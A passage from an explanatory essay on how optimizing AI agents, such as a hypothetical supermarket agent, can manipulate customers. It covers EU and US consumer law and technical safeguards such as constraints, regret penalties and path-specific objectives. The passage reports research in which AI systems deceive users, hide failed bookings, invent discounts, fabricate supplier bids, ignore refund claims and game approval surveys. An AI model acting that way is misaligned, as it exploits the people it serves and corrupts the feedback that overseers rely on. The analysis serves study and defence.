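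To test whether the agent's chocolate offer changes customers' habits, the supermarket could make the offer to a random half of the customers the agent selected, stop after a month and compare what the two halves buy at full price afterwards. If those who received the offer keep buying more sweets, the offer has changed their habits. If the difference disappears when the offers stop, the offer was probably prompting them to act on an impulse they already had. The supermarket would still need to check whether the agent's choice of offer depended on the later purchases.

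An influence that only serves an impulse can still be harmful. The worst behaviour in the study was the therapy chatbot telling people what they already wanted to hear, in conversations of a single exchange. The distinction matters more when an operator decides what to do next. Stopping the influence may be enough if it only served an impulse, but the experiment on X suggests that some changes remain after the influence stops.

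### What this means for views that require intent

An editor who worked out each reader's politics, fed them articles to make them angry and then profited from their loyalty would be manipulating them on almost any definition. The simulated recommender followed the same steps, so it is hard to accept that it harmed its users without manipulating them, as someone who thinks manipulation requires intent could say.

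A defender of these views could instead argue that the software has a kind of intent. The simulated recommender meets the criterion of adapting its behaviour to its effects, since it provoked users only when doing so increased its reward. It fits less well with the stricter definition, which requires reasoning or planning. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation, but it doesn't need to represent users' opinions or why showing them right-wing articles increases reward. The recommender can therefore follow a manipulative strategy without anything like a concept of manipulation.

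Language models can write out their reasoning, but that reasoning may not be reliable evidence of intent. When Williams and colleagues asked their therapy chatbot for its reasoning, it often showed a willingness to deceive users, but it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for them. If that reasoning is genuine, the chatbot sincerely wanted to help but was badly mistaken about how, and it may have met Noggle's 1996 condition less clearly than a cynical salesman would. However, training seems to have distorted the written reasoning to fit whatever earned approval. The chatbot also behaved differently when only the user's character changed, which is more reliable evidence that it was targeting people, though it leaves the question of intent open.

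The remaining option is to look for the intention in the operator. The chain intended to raise spending, not to exploit anyone's cravings, so a view that requires an intention to manipulate would clear it. Baron, who asks about recklessness, and Klenk, who asks about indifference, don't require that intention. On either view, the chain becomes harder to defend as evidence accumulates. An operator that gives an agent personal histories, a long horizon and a reward for spending has combined the conditions under which simulated systems learned to target or change people. Nobody knows how often deployed systems do the same, so the research doesn't show that the chain knew what its agent would do, but it does give the chain a reason to check.

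## Where the law draws the line

European and American regulators rarely have to prove what the supermarket's agent intended. Most of the relevant rules concern a practice's actual or likely effect on customers, and they hold the chain responsible whether a person or a program designed the practice. The laws differ in what else a regulator must prove and in whether they cover store shelves as well as digital interfaces.

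### Distorted decisions

The European Union's basic rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers selling to consumers online and in shops. Its general clause bans practices that both fall short of "professional diligence", roughly the care customers can expect from an honest trader, and are likely to "materially distort" the average consumer's behaviour. To materially distort behaviour means to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made.

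The agent's log shows that the ticked box changed decisions, adding 27 magazines per 100 orders. But a clearer price label changes decisions too, so a regulator also has to show that the box made people less able to decide. This requirement is close to Noggle's criterion of a fault in the person's thinking. Separate rules on aggressive practices cover pressure, including harassment, coercion and "undue influence".

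The directive describes the average consumer as "reasonably observant and circumspect", but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted, in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, that cognitive biases can still impair such a person's decisions. It also held that offering a loan and an unrelated insurance policy together was not automatically unfair. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, goes further and calls for a definition that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online.

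Article 25 of the Digital Services Act of 2022 more directly bars online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million, partly over its blue check marks. X sold these to anyone without properly checking the buyer's identity, so users could mistake a paying account for a verified one.

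Article 25 wouldn't apply to the supermarket's app, which isn't a platform because it sells the chain's own goods. Platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, publish what their users supply. The article also excludes any practice that the 2005 directive or EU data-protection law already covers.

### The AI Act's higher threshold

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour, in much the same sense as under the 2005 directive, and the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", under the same two conditions.

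The ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques could still apply to the chain, even though nobody there planned to manipulate anyone, because it covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, a system can fall under the ban without anyone intending manipulation. For example, it might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn better ratings from the people who score its answers. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned them in the second way, with simulated users.

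Disclosure doesn't guarantee a defence either. The act's preamble covers both techniques that people don't notice and techniques that they know about but are "not able to control or resist", which makes it broader than the covert-influence view. If a default keeps most of its effect after people read about it, as in the advance-directive experiment, a notice may not satisfy the law.

Significant harm is the harder condition to meet. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. Each unwanted magazine costs a customer at most $2. But if the app takes 5,000 orders a week in each branch, and the ticked box adds 17.7 unwanted magazines per 100 orders, as in the refund test described earlier, customers would lose about $92,000 a year at one branch and about $46 million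 across 500 branches. The article covers harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could argue that these losses should be counted together. That argument is far from certain to succeed, because the preamble says that common and lawful commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The late-evening chocolate offer probably falls outside Article 5(1)(b). Under the guidelines, a temporary hardship such as unemployment or heavy debt can count as a social or economic situation, but a state that anyone might experience, such as loneliness, does not. A craving for sweets at nine in the evening seems to be that kind of state too.

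### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive. The Commission argues in its explanatory memorandum that the old rules are still necessary but date from a market without personalisation, influencer marketing or subscription-based digital services. The act would keep the general clause and the existing list of banned practices, and add rules on digital selling. It would apply directly in all 27 member states, replacing their national versions of the directive.

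None of this binds the chain yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, a period the blog describes as short for redesigning so many interfaces.

Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a supermarket with an app.

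The general ban doesn't resolve the philosophers' dispute about what manipulation is. A blacklist partly avoids the dispute by naming practices that are unfair in all circumstances, much like the approach Sunstein recommends. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) counts 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. They include creating a false impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. *EU moves to outlaw dark patterns and subscription traps* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups.

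The Commission could add dark patterns to the list by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't have to go through the full legislative process. The faster process matters because an optimizing agent can find a new tactic in a week. Regulators would still need the general ban for patterns not yet listed. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether the power is lawful, because EU treaties reserve the essential elements of legislation for the legislature.

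The Commission could also investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a chain with sales of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Critics disagree about whether the act goes too far or not far enough. Before the Commission published its text, the law firm Freshfields warned that the act might duplicate existing rules and ban features that users value. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign network European Digital Rights in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also wants the overlap with the Digital Services Act clarified, but supports the blacklist. She accepts that existing law often prohibits these designs, but argues that regulators have had to prove unfairness case by case and that the designs have spread anyway. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will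 benefit consumers* (2026) cites a Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97 percent of the most popular websites and apps. Given that evidence, the case for simpler rules seems strong, even where they forbid little that is new.

#### Who counts as vulnerable

When a practice targets vulnerable people, EU regulators can judge it by its effect on them instead of on the average consumer. The 2005 directive defines vulnerability by "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The new version would cover disability, age, credulity, and any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

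In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the test is too demanding, because exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can also change how people respond to a sales pitch. Both have a point, since the wording would help a recently bereaved customer when a funeral company presses them to buy extras, but probably not a tired shopper when a supermarket offers them chocolate.

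A separate article on advertising might not help her either. It would ban targeting based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health information. The ban would cover the chain if its profile identified customers with an eating disorder, but a record of when people buy sweets is not obviously health data. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, and that the article omits it.

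### An off switch for addictive features

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that "addictive design" appears for the first time in the operative provisions of two EU legislative texts, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act (a September 2026 proposal on children's safety online). Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act recognizes that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive use. Companies would have to let people switch such features off.

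The act would also state that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", so a design could distort someone's economic behaviour by keeping her scrolling, even if she never buys anything.

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected the idea partly because the change could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen defended the decision as proportionate. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that she said "For adults, we want choice and transparency" and added that many consumers want access to these features. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the opt-out a "historic mistake". The Social Democratic group wants the features to stay off until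 users explicitly consent.

Virkkunen's argument supports keeping the features available, which a default of "off" would also do. The experiments on defaults suggest that many people keep whatever setting they find, so the choice of default matters a good deal. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured an opt-in. That is weak evidence of what users in general want, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action. A default of "off" could also keep people from features they would have enjoyed. A service could avoid both problems by asking each new user to choose "on" or "off", with neither preselected and both equally easy to select.

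Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that irritating settings could turn the public against the rules, as cookie banners did. She asks whether a company could use the off switch as a defence when the feature itself is manipulative. The final text should rule that out, since the switch doesn't protect customers who never find it.

### AI agents that shop for people

The act's rules on AI agents, Articles 26 and 27, don't apply to an agent like the supermarket's. They cover automated systems that make contracts on a consumer's behalf, such as an assistant that orders the weekly groceries. Dolejš explains that a trader offering such a system would have to make users choose whether to approve every contract, approve only some (such as those above a certain price), or let the agent buy without asking. Users could change this setting at any time.

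The law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the impact assessment cites, considers this the most innovative part of the proposal. A duty to provide information is meant to stop such assistants from becoming "double agents" that serve someone besides their user. An agent that rearranges a shop openly works for the seller, so it has no such conflict. Article 10 would apply to the chain's screens, and the general clause would apply to its shelves.

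### The shelf and the screen

Article 10 covers only online interfaces. A physical shop would remain under the general unfairness rules, so two similar changes by the same agent could face different tests. Suppose the agent hides eggs three menus deep in the app because people who search for them buy other things on the way. A regulator could ask whether this manipulates consumers or distorts their behaviour. If the agent moves the eggs to the far end of a physical shop for the same reason, the regulator must also show a lack of professional diligence, which may be hard because shops have put staples at the back for decades.

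The Commission says it wants to give consumers the same protection online as offline, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The proposal would make the online rules on manipulative design stricter.

There are reasons for the law to treat screens and shops differently. A company can change a screen in seconds, show each person a different version and record every tap, while an inspector who walks into a shop sees the same shelves as everyone else. The evidence of harm is also stronger for screens. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, mild dark patterns more than doubled acceptance of an identity-theft protection plan, whereas the largest trial of slow music found no detectable effect on total sales.

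These reasons justify treating an ordinary shop differently from an ordinary website. They are much weaker for a shop with an optimizing agent, where staff move shelves every night according to sales data, and weaker still if electronic price labels or screens in the aisles respond to whoever is standing there. A better dividing line would be whether the operator automatically adjusts the setting in response to what people do. That would cover the shop with the agent but not a grocer who moves the olive oil once a year.

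Sibony and colleagues also object that the Commission could extend only the blacklist's section on digital practices by delegated act. A ban on a new trick in physical shops would therefore have to wait for Parliament and the Council, even if the Commission had already banned its digital counterpart. They would extend the power to the whole list, which seems sensible whatever happens to Article 10.

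### Consent and cancellation in the United States

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulation, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. It is unfair if it causes "substantial injury" that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Neither test requires intent to harm.

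The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 applies when an online seller treats a customer's silence or failure to refuse as agreement. The seller must disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get "express informed consent" and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges.

In June 2023 the FTC used this law to sue Amazon over Prime, its paid membership. The agency alleged that Amazon's checkout made it hard to buy without joining, and that some buttons for completing a purchase also started a membership without making that clear. Cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Shortly before the trial, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms.

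Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling easy.

The refund scheme had to identify which buyers wanted what they bought, the same problem the supermarket had. Amazon would automatically pay people who had joined through the disputed screens and used Prime's benefits no more than three times in a year. Others could file a claim. Low use is only a rough sign that someone didn't want a membership, because a person may join gladly and then forget about it. But using it doesn't require people to remember a checkout from years earlier, and Amazon already has the data.

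Efforts to require easy cancellation everywhere have had less success. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of costs and alternatives. The court did not decide that the rule was too strict. The FTC restarted the rulemaking process in early 2026 by asking for public comments.

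The FTC can still bring individual cases under the 2010 law. In August 2025 it sued the operator of the LA Fitness gyms, alleging that members had to cancel in person or by post. Some states go further. California requires businesses to let people cancel the same way they signed up, so a gym that sells memberships in an app could not accept cancellations only by phone.

### The music, the box and the countdown

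| Law | Slow music | Pre-ticked magazine | False countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law now | Probably lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Lawful without serious harm | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Digital Fairness Act, as proposed | Probably lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| US federal law | Probably lawful | Uncertain | Unlawful |

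A false countdown is the easiest case. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists falsely stating that an offer is available only "for a very limited time" in order to rush people into a decision. The ban applies to a card on a shelf as well as to an app, and a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone believed the claim. In the United States, a false countdown is a false claim about the terms of a sale. If the five-minute discount were genuine, a regulator would have to argue that the time pressure itself was unfair.

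Since 2014, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required traders to get a customer's express consent to any extra payment. They can't infer that consent from an option the customer has to reject, such as a ticked box. A customer charged this way can get the $2 back. The rule covers both keen cooks who wanted the magazine and people who missed the tick, so no one has to work out who belongs to which group. It doesn't apply to an employer's pension form, which doesn't sell a customer anything extra.

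The chain has more room to argue under American law. Because the label is accurate and one tap removes the tick, the chain could say that nobody was misled and anyone could have avoided the charge. The FTC could reply that many people predictably miss such boxes and that small losses to many customers can amount to substantial injury. It could also invoke the 2010 law, since the shop treats leaving the box ticked as agreement to buy. An untouched box is poor evidence of express consent, so the FTC probably has the better argument.

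A regulator would have little basis for acting against the music under either legal system. The music contains no claims and doesn't block any choices, and because shoppers can hear it, it isn't subliminal in the usual sense. The Commission's AI Act guidelines mention background audio that changes people's moods, but the system in their example causes enough anxiety and distress to lead to significant harm, which is far more serious than overpaying for cheese. A regulator using the general clause would need evidence that slow music impairs shoppers' judgment, for example by making them lose track of time, but the existing trials measured sales rather than judgment.

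## How to train an optimizing agent to respect the limits

The law prohibits the countdown and, at least in Europe, the ticked box. But the agent will keep whatever raises spending until the chain restricts what it can do, rewards it for something else or gives it better norms.

### Limits on what the agent may do

The simplest method is to prevent the agent from using certain designs. A bandit algorithm picks from a fixed set of screens, so the operator can delete the ones that break a rule. If the agent writes its own screens, a filter has to check them before customers see them. Two rules would cover many of the worst designs: the app makes no false claims, and refusing an offer takes no more effort than accepting it.

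The chain can build both rules into the software the agent uses. For example, it could let the agent show a countdown only through a component that reads the end time from the pricing system, so no timer could restart at the same price. It could also reject any screen on which "no" takes more taps than "yes". This would rule out the magazine box, because accepting takes no taps and refusing takes one.

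The ban on false claims addresses many of the faulty beliefs that concern Noggle, and the equal-effort rule answers much of the objection to pressure. Neither rule requires anyone to decide how much a customer ought to want a magazine.

Some field evidence suggests that an agent can sell under such rules. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, an AI sales assistant that chats with shoppers, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. The trial randomly assigned visitors to Javo, to a general-purpose model in the same chat window, to no agent or, on some sites, to human staff. Instructions and a filter barred both AI agents from using false urgency, false scarcity, invented discounts, invented reviews and wording that shames people for refusing. Javo still raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent compared with no agent, and returns and complaints didn't rise.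 Auditors found forbidden pressure in 0.01 percent of Javo's messages, or about one message in total across the 2,000 conversations they sampled.

Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and reports no independent review. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Javo beat the general-purpose model by 16.9 percent in revenue per visitor but beat having no agent by only 10.0 percent. This implies that the general-purpose model lowered revenue by about 6 percent, although only 8 percent of visitors wrote to it. Since neither AI agent was allowed to lie, the trial also can't show how much revenue the rules cost.

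Rules that exist only in an agent's instructions are weaker. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a benchmark for AI salespeople, found that agents occasionally invented discounts to close a sale despite explicit instructions to follow their guidelines.

Even a well-enforced rule covers only what its writers thought of. The two rules remove the countdown from the supermarket's log, but they leave the slow music, the long walk between the milk and the eggs, and the chocolate offer, which is truthful and takes one tap to decline. The warm tint over the meat would probably stay too, because it contains no text for a filter that checks claims.

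An agent can also obey a rule in a way its designers didn't want. If it controls prices as well as screens, it can make the countdown true by ending the discount after five minutes. *EvoEmo* (2025), which optimized AI sellers for their payoff in price negotiations, describes a seller threatening to raise its price unless the buyer committed within five rounds. If the seller carries out that threat, it has made no false claim. A ban on false claims would cover other sellers' lies about a product's condition or the demand for it.

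The chain can restrict the agent's data as well as its actions. Javo didn't ask about or infer customers' age, health or financial hardship. An agent without purchase histories couldn't single out people who had gone weeks without sweets, but it also couldn't warn a customer with a nut allergy that her usual biscuits have a new recipe.

### Rewarding purchases that people stand by

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is whether people end up better off in their own judgment, which suggests changing the agent's objective. The chain could ask a random sample of buyers whether they want to keep their purchase or get a refund, as in the magazine test, and base the agent's reward on their answers. Milli's team applied the same idea to social media by building a feed from tweets people said they wanted.

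Suppose the agent is testing two changes. Better aisle signs add $0.40 to the average visit, of which customers later regret $0.05. A false timer adds $1.00, of which they regret $0.60. The chain scores each change by the spending it adds minus a weight, *w*, times the spending customers regret.

| Weight on regret | Score of better signs | Score of false timer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.40 | $1.00 |
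| 1 | $0.35 | $0.40 |
| 1.5 | $0.325 | $0.10 |
| 2 | $0.30 | −$0.20 |

The timer still wins at a weight of 1, even though regretted spending then counts for nothing. It produces $0.40 of spending that nobody regrets, compared with $0.35 for the signs. The signs score higher only when 0.40 − 0.05*w* is greater than 1.00 − 0.60*w*, which happens when *w* is above 0.60/0.55, or about 1.09.

Even that weight is enough only if the agent must choose between the signs and the timer. An agent that can make both changes will add the timer as long as the timer's own score is positive, so the weight has to exceed 1.00/0.60, or about 1.67. If the survey captures only half of people's regret, both thresholds double.

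The agent can also influence the survey answers. If it writes the refund screen, it might learn to put "Most customers love this!" beside the question. Williams and colleagues' chatbot similarly earned approval by hiding failed bookings.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why this problem is hard to escape. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its reward is her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her at the start.

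Using her original wishes has the opposite fault. If a customer tells the shop's app in January that she wants no sweets and changes her mind in June, an agent that still follows the January answer will overrule her. It may also try to keep her from changing her mind. Acting on someone's early wishes can also make them miserable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that scores everything by his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

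The chain can reduce the first problem by keeping the survey out of the agent's control and asking some customers before they shop and others weeks later. If the two groups' answers agree, the chain has a reasonable measure of considered judgment, but if they differ, someone has to choose which answer counts.

Some influence produces little measurable regret. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that promoted those books, 61.2 percent did, and the vast majority didn't notice the steering. Yet *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that when people could swap their book for $1, those who had used the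 chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep it.

A penalty on regret might therefore have done little to discourage the chatbot from nearly tripling sponsored choices. This may be because many of the books suited people equally well, in which case the main losers were the publishers whose books the chatbot passed over. Asking customers won't reveal that harm, as with the supermarket's own-brand cereal.

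### Removing the reward for changing people

If the agent earns more by reviving a customer's sugar habit, the chain can exclude that gain from the agent's reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into parts the agent may use to raise its reward and "delicate" parts it may not. A person's preferences are delicate because it is hard to say what they should be, and tampering with them can easily do harm. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects on the score that don't pass through the delicate parts.

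Let *a* be an action, *Z*(*a*) the customer's later tastes if the agent takes it, and *Z*(0) her later tastes if the agent takes a default action instead. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest expected reward given *Z*(*a*). A path-specific agent calculates the reward of every action using *Z*(0), so it gains nothing in training from changing her tastes.

Suppose the chocolate offer earns $1 tonight and, by restarting a habit, another $3 over the next month. Offering the customer her usual yoghurt earns $1.50 tonight and changes nothing afterwards. An ordinary agent that counts revenue over the whole month compares $4 with $1.50 and offers the chocolate. A path-specific agent leaves out the $3 that comes from the habit, compares $1 with $1.50 and offers the yoghurt.

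The agent can still respond to changes it didn't cause. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a robot hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way round. If the person has already fallen in, it takes the short path. Likewise, the supermarket's agent could keep recommending vegetarian food to a customer who gave up meat for her own reasons.

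This method suits views on which manipulation requires intent, since Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as an agent that doesn't intend to affect the delicate parts. It is less useful to people who judge an influence by its effects. If the chocolate earned $2 tonight instead of $1, the path-specific agent would offer it, and the habit would still return.

Farquhar and colleagues found this limit in their own simulation, in which users became more interested in whatever topics a recommender showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method protects people only if their preferences are "stable", meaning that an agent with no reason to change them is unlikely to change them for the worse.

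It also needs a model of the customer, because beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't separate effects that work by changing a person's tastes from those that don't. The chain would have to simulate its shoppers, and a path-specific agent trained on a poor simulation could still learn to exploit real ones.

Rewarding each visit separately is an easier way to remove the $3, but it also hides delayed costs. An agent rewarded only for today's sales never learns that the tinted meat disappointed some customers at home, who now buy their steak elsewhere.

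#### Penalizing the shift itself

In the terms of Carroll et al.'s *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a path-specific objective hides the incentive to change people. The agent could still gain by changing them, but training ignores that gain. The alternative is to penalize the change heavily enough that the agent no longer gains from it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's preferences and predicts how an untried recommender would change them. An operator can then compare recommenders before releasing any of them.

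One way to train a safer recommender is to score each item three times: by the user's current preferences, by the preferences she started with, and by those she would have had if she had seen random recommendations. Adding the scores favours items she would like under all three sets of preferences. The table gives the results for simulated users, from the version of the experiment in which the recommenders trained on the users' true behaviour.

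| Recommender, trained for long-term results | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, users were keen on the items they saw, but those items would have had slightly negative value under the preferences users started with. With the penalty, the recommender showed them items they would have liked all along.

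The sum rose partly because the second recommender was trained to increase it. Engagement fell by 30 percent, though Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call the loss slight. A simple recommender that looked only one step ahead scored higher, at 5.71. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also designed the simulation to reward manipulation.

Their model of users was least reliable where an operator would need it most. When the recommenders were trained on the model instead of the true users, it overestimated the unpenalized recommender's sum as 7.17, compared with a true sum of 3.36. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, which may be enough for an operator to choose between them.

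Not every operator wants to remove this incentive. *ProRL* (2026) trains recommenders to move a user's tastes towards an item the platform has picked, through a series of items the user is likely to accept. Daphne led Gabby from option A to option D in much the same way. Some users may be glad to discover a new kind of film, but the platform chooses which kind they are led to.

#### Change compared with what

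Both methods need a baseline for how people would have changed without the agent, as does measuring harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how preferences usually develop, or assuming preferences stay as they are. The last option is the easiest, but people's tastes change even without the agent.

Random recommendations are meant to approximate having no recommender, but they aren't neutral. If a third of a shop's products are sweets, a random display advertises sweets a third of the time. The shop as it was before the agent arrived seems a better baseline, but its managers had already put chocolate by the till to tempt people. And if the supermarket across the road installs an agent too, customers' "natural" tastes will include that agent's influence.

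Natural change may not be good, either. If someone's diet is slowly getting worse on her own, the agent would cater to the worse diet. An app that taught her to cook could incur a penalty for changing her.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose a stricter rule that doesn't require anyone to decide which changes are good. It permits a policy only if every version of the person that could come about would rate the policy at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The aisle signs would probably pass. The chocolate offer would fail if the customer's earlier self, who had resolved to give up sweets, objected to it, however much her later self enjoyed the chocolate.

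The drawback is that a person's possible selves often disagree so much that the rule allows the agent to do nothing at all. That would make a therapy chatbot useless, but it would be less of a problem for a supermarket, which can still sell food if its agent leaves the shelves alone. All eight objectives that Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare either leave some incentive for unwanted influence or are too cautious for many uses.

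### Stating the norm in words

A language-model agent can follow a norm that nobody has turned into a formula. Its developer writes down how the model should behave and trains it to follow that description, hoping it will apply the norm to cases no one listed. This suits Klenk's view, because an operator can ask the agent to prefer methods that help shoppers see their reasons. It also suits Cohen's view, which requires judging several features at once to recognize manipulation.

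Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets operators restrict what Claude does but not turn it against the users it serves. It lists false urgency, threats and the exploitation of emotions as forms of manipulation that operators can't authorize. It also suggests a test close to the covert-influence view: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

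OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, forbids them to steer users to pursue their own agenda, for example through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. That rule leaves open what a model should do when the agenda is the shop's. Both documents also deal mainly with conversations. A shopper who walks past a shelf that an agent arranged isn't talking to the agent, so it is less clear which user protections apply to her.

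Tests suggest that models often violate written norms when an operator asks for sales. In experiments by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots running on five leading models promoted sponsored books as instructed. When the chatbots were also instructed to conceal their intent, fewer than 10 percent of people detected the steering. A visible "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the steering's effect.

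*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models and found that adding a request of about thirty tokens (word-sized pieces of text) to the user's prompt removed the bias towards sponsored products in all of them. But this helps only customers who know to ask, and it doesn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products.

An operator can shift a model's judgment without asking for anything improper. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models on documents from an invented manufacturer, such as a report of rising workplace accidents with a reassuring note from the safety coordinator. Some instructions made maximizing profitability the model's main goal, while warning against both needless alarms and missed risks. These instructions raised the share of responses dismissing the risk by 6.8 percentage points and cut the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4 to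 60.5 percent. The models almost always acknowledged the risk in their reasoning, but when given the profit goal, they more often cited profit as a reason to dismiss it.

Adding the norm to the goal did little. In a follow-up with four models, a goal of profit alone raised dismissals by 8.3 points, and a goal of profit plus safety raised them by 6.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Only a goal of safety alone left judgments roughly unchanged. If selling works the same way, a chain that tells its agent to "maximize sales and treat customers fairly" may get an agent that behaves much like one told only to maximize sales. Chen and colleagues' plain instruction to avoid deceptive designs also had only a small effect.

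The models in So's study differed widely, however. Two moved by more than 15 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model hardly moved. Training can apparently make a model resistant to this pressure, at least when the question is about safety. The resistance is less certain to carry over to selling, where it can be harder to tell pleasing the operator from harming the customer.

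A newer Claude model behaved worse in a simulated business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a test by Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market, in which the model ran vending machines for a simulated year. It finished with a record average balance of $11,182. It also fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A model might treat real customers better than simulated ones, but an operator would be unwise to count on it.

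Further training on sales could also weaken an agent's norms. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among language models bargaining with one another, and warned that training agents to maximize financial returns could create the same risk.

### When to set a price and when to set a limit

An agent trained with a penalty for manipulation will still use a trick that earns enough to outweigh the penalty. Suppose the chain sets the weight on regret at 1.2, which makes the signs score higher than the timer. The agent then finds a timer three times as strong, which adds $3.00 of spending per visit, $1.80 of it regretted. The new timer scores $0.84 and the signs only $0.34, so the agent chooses the timer, although customers regret the same share of the spending as they did with the old one.

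A prohibition applies no matter how much breaking it would increase sales. When false timers are prohibited, the agent has no stronger version to discover, and it puts up the signs at any weight below 8.

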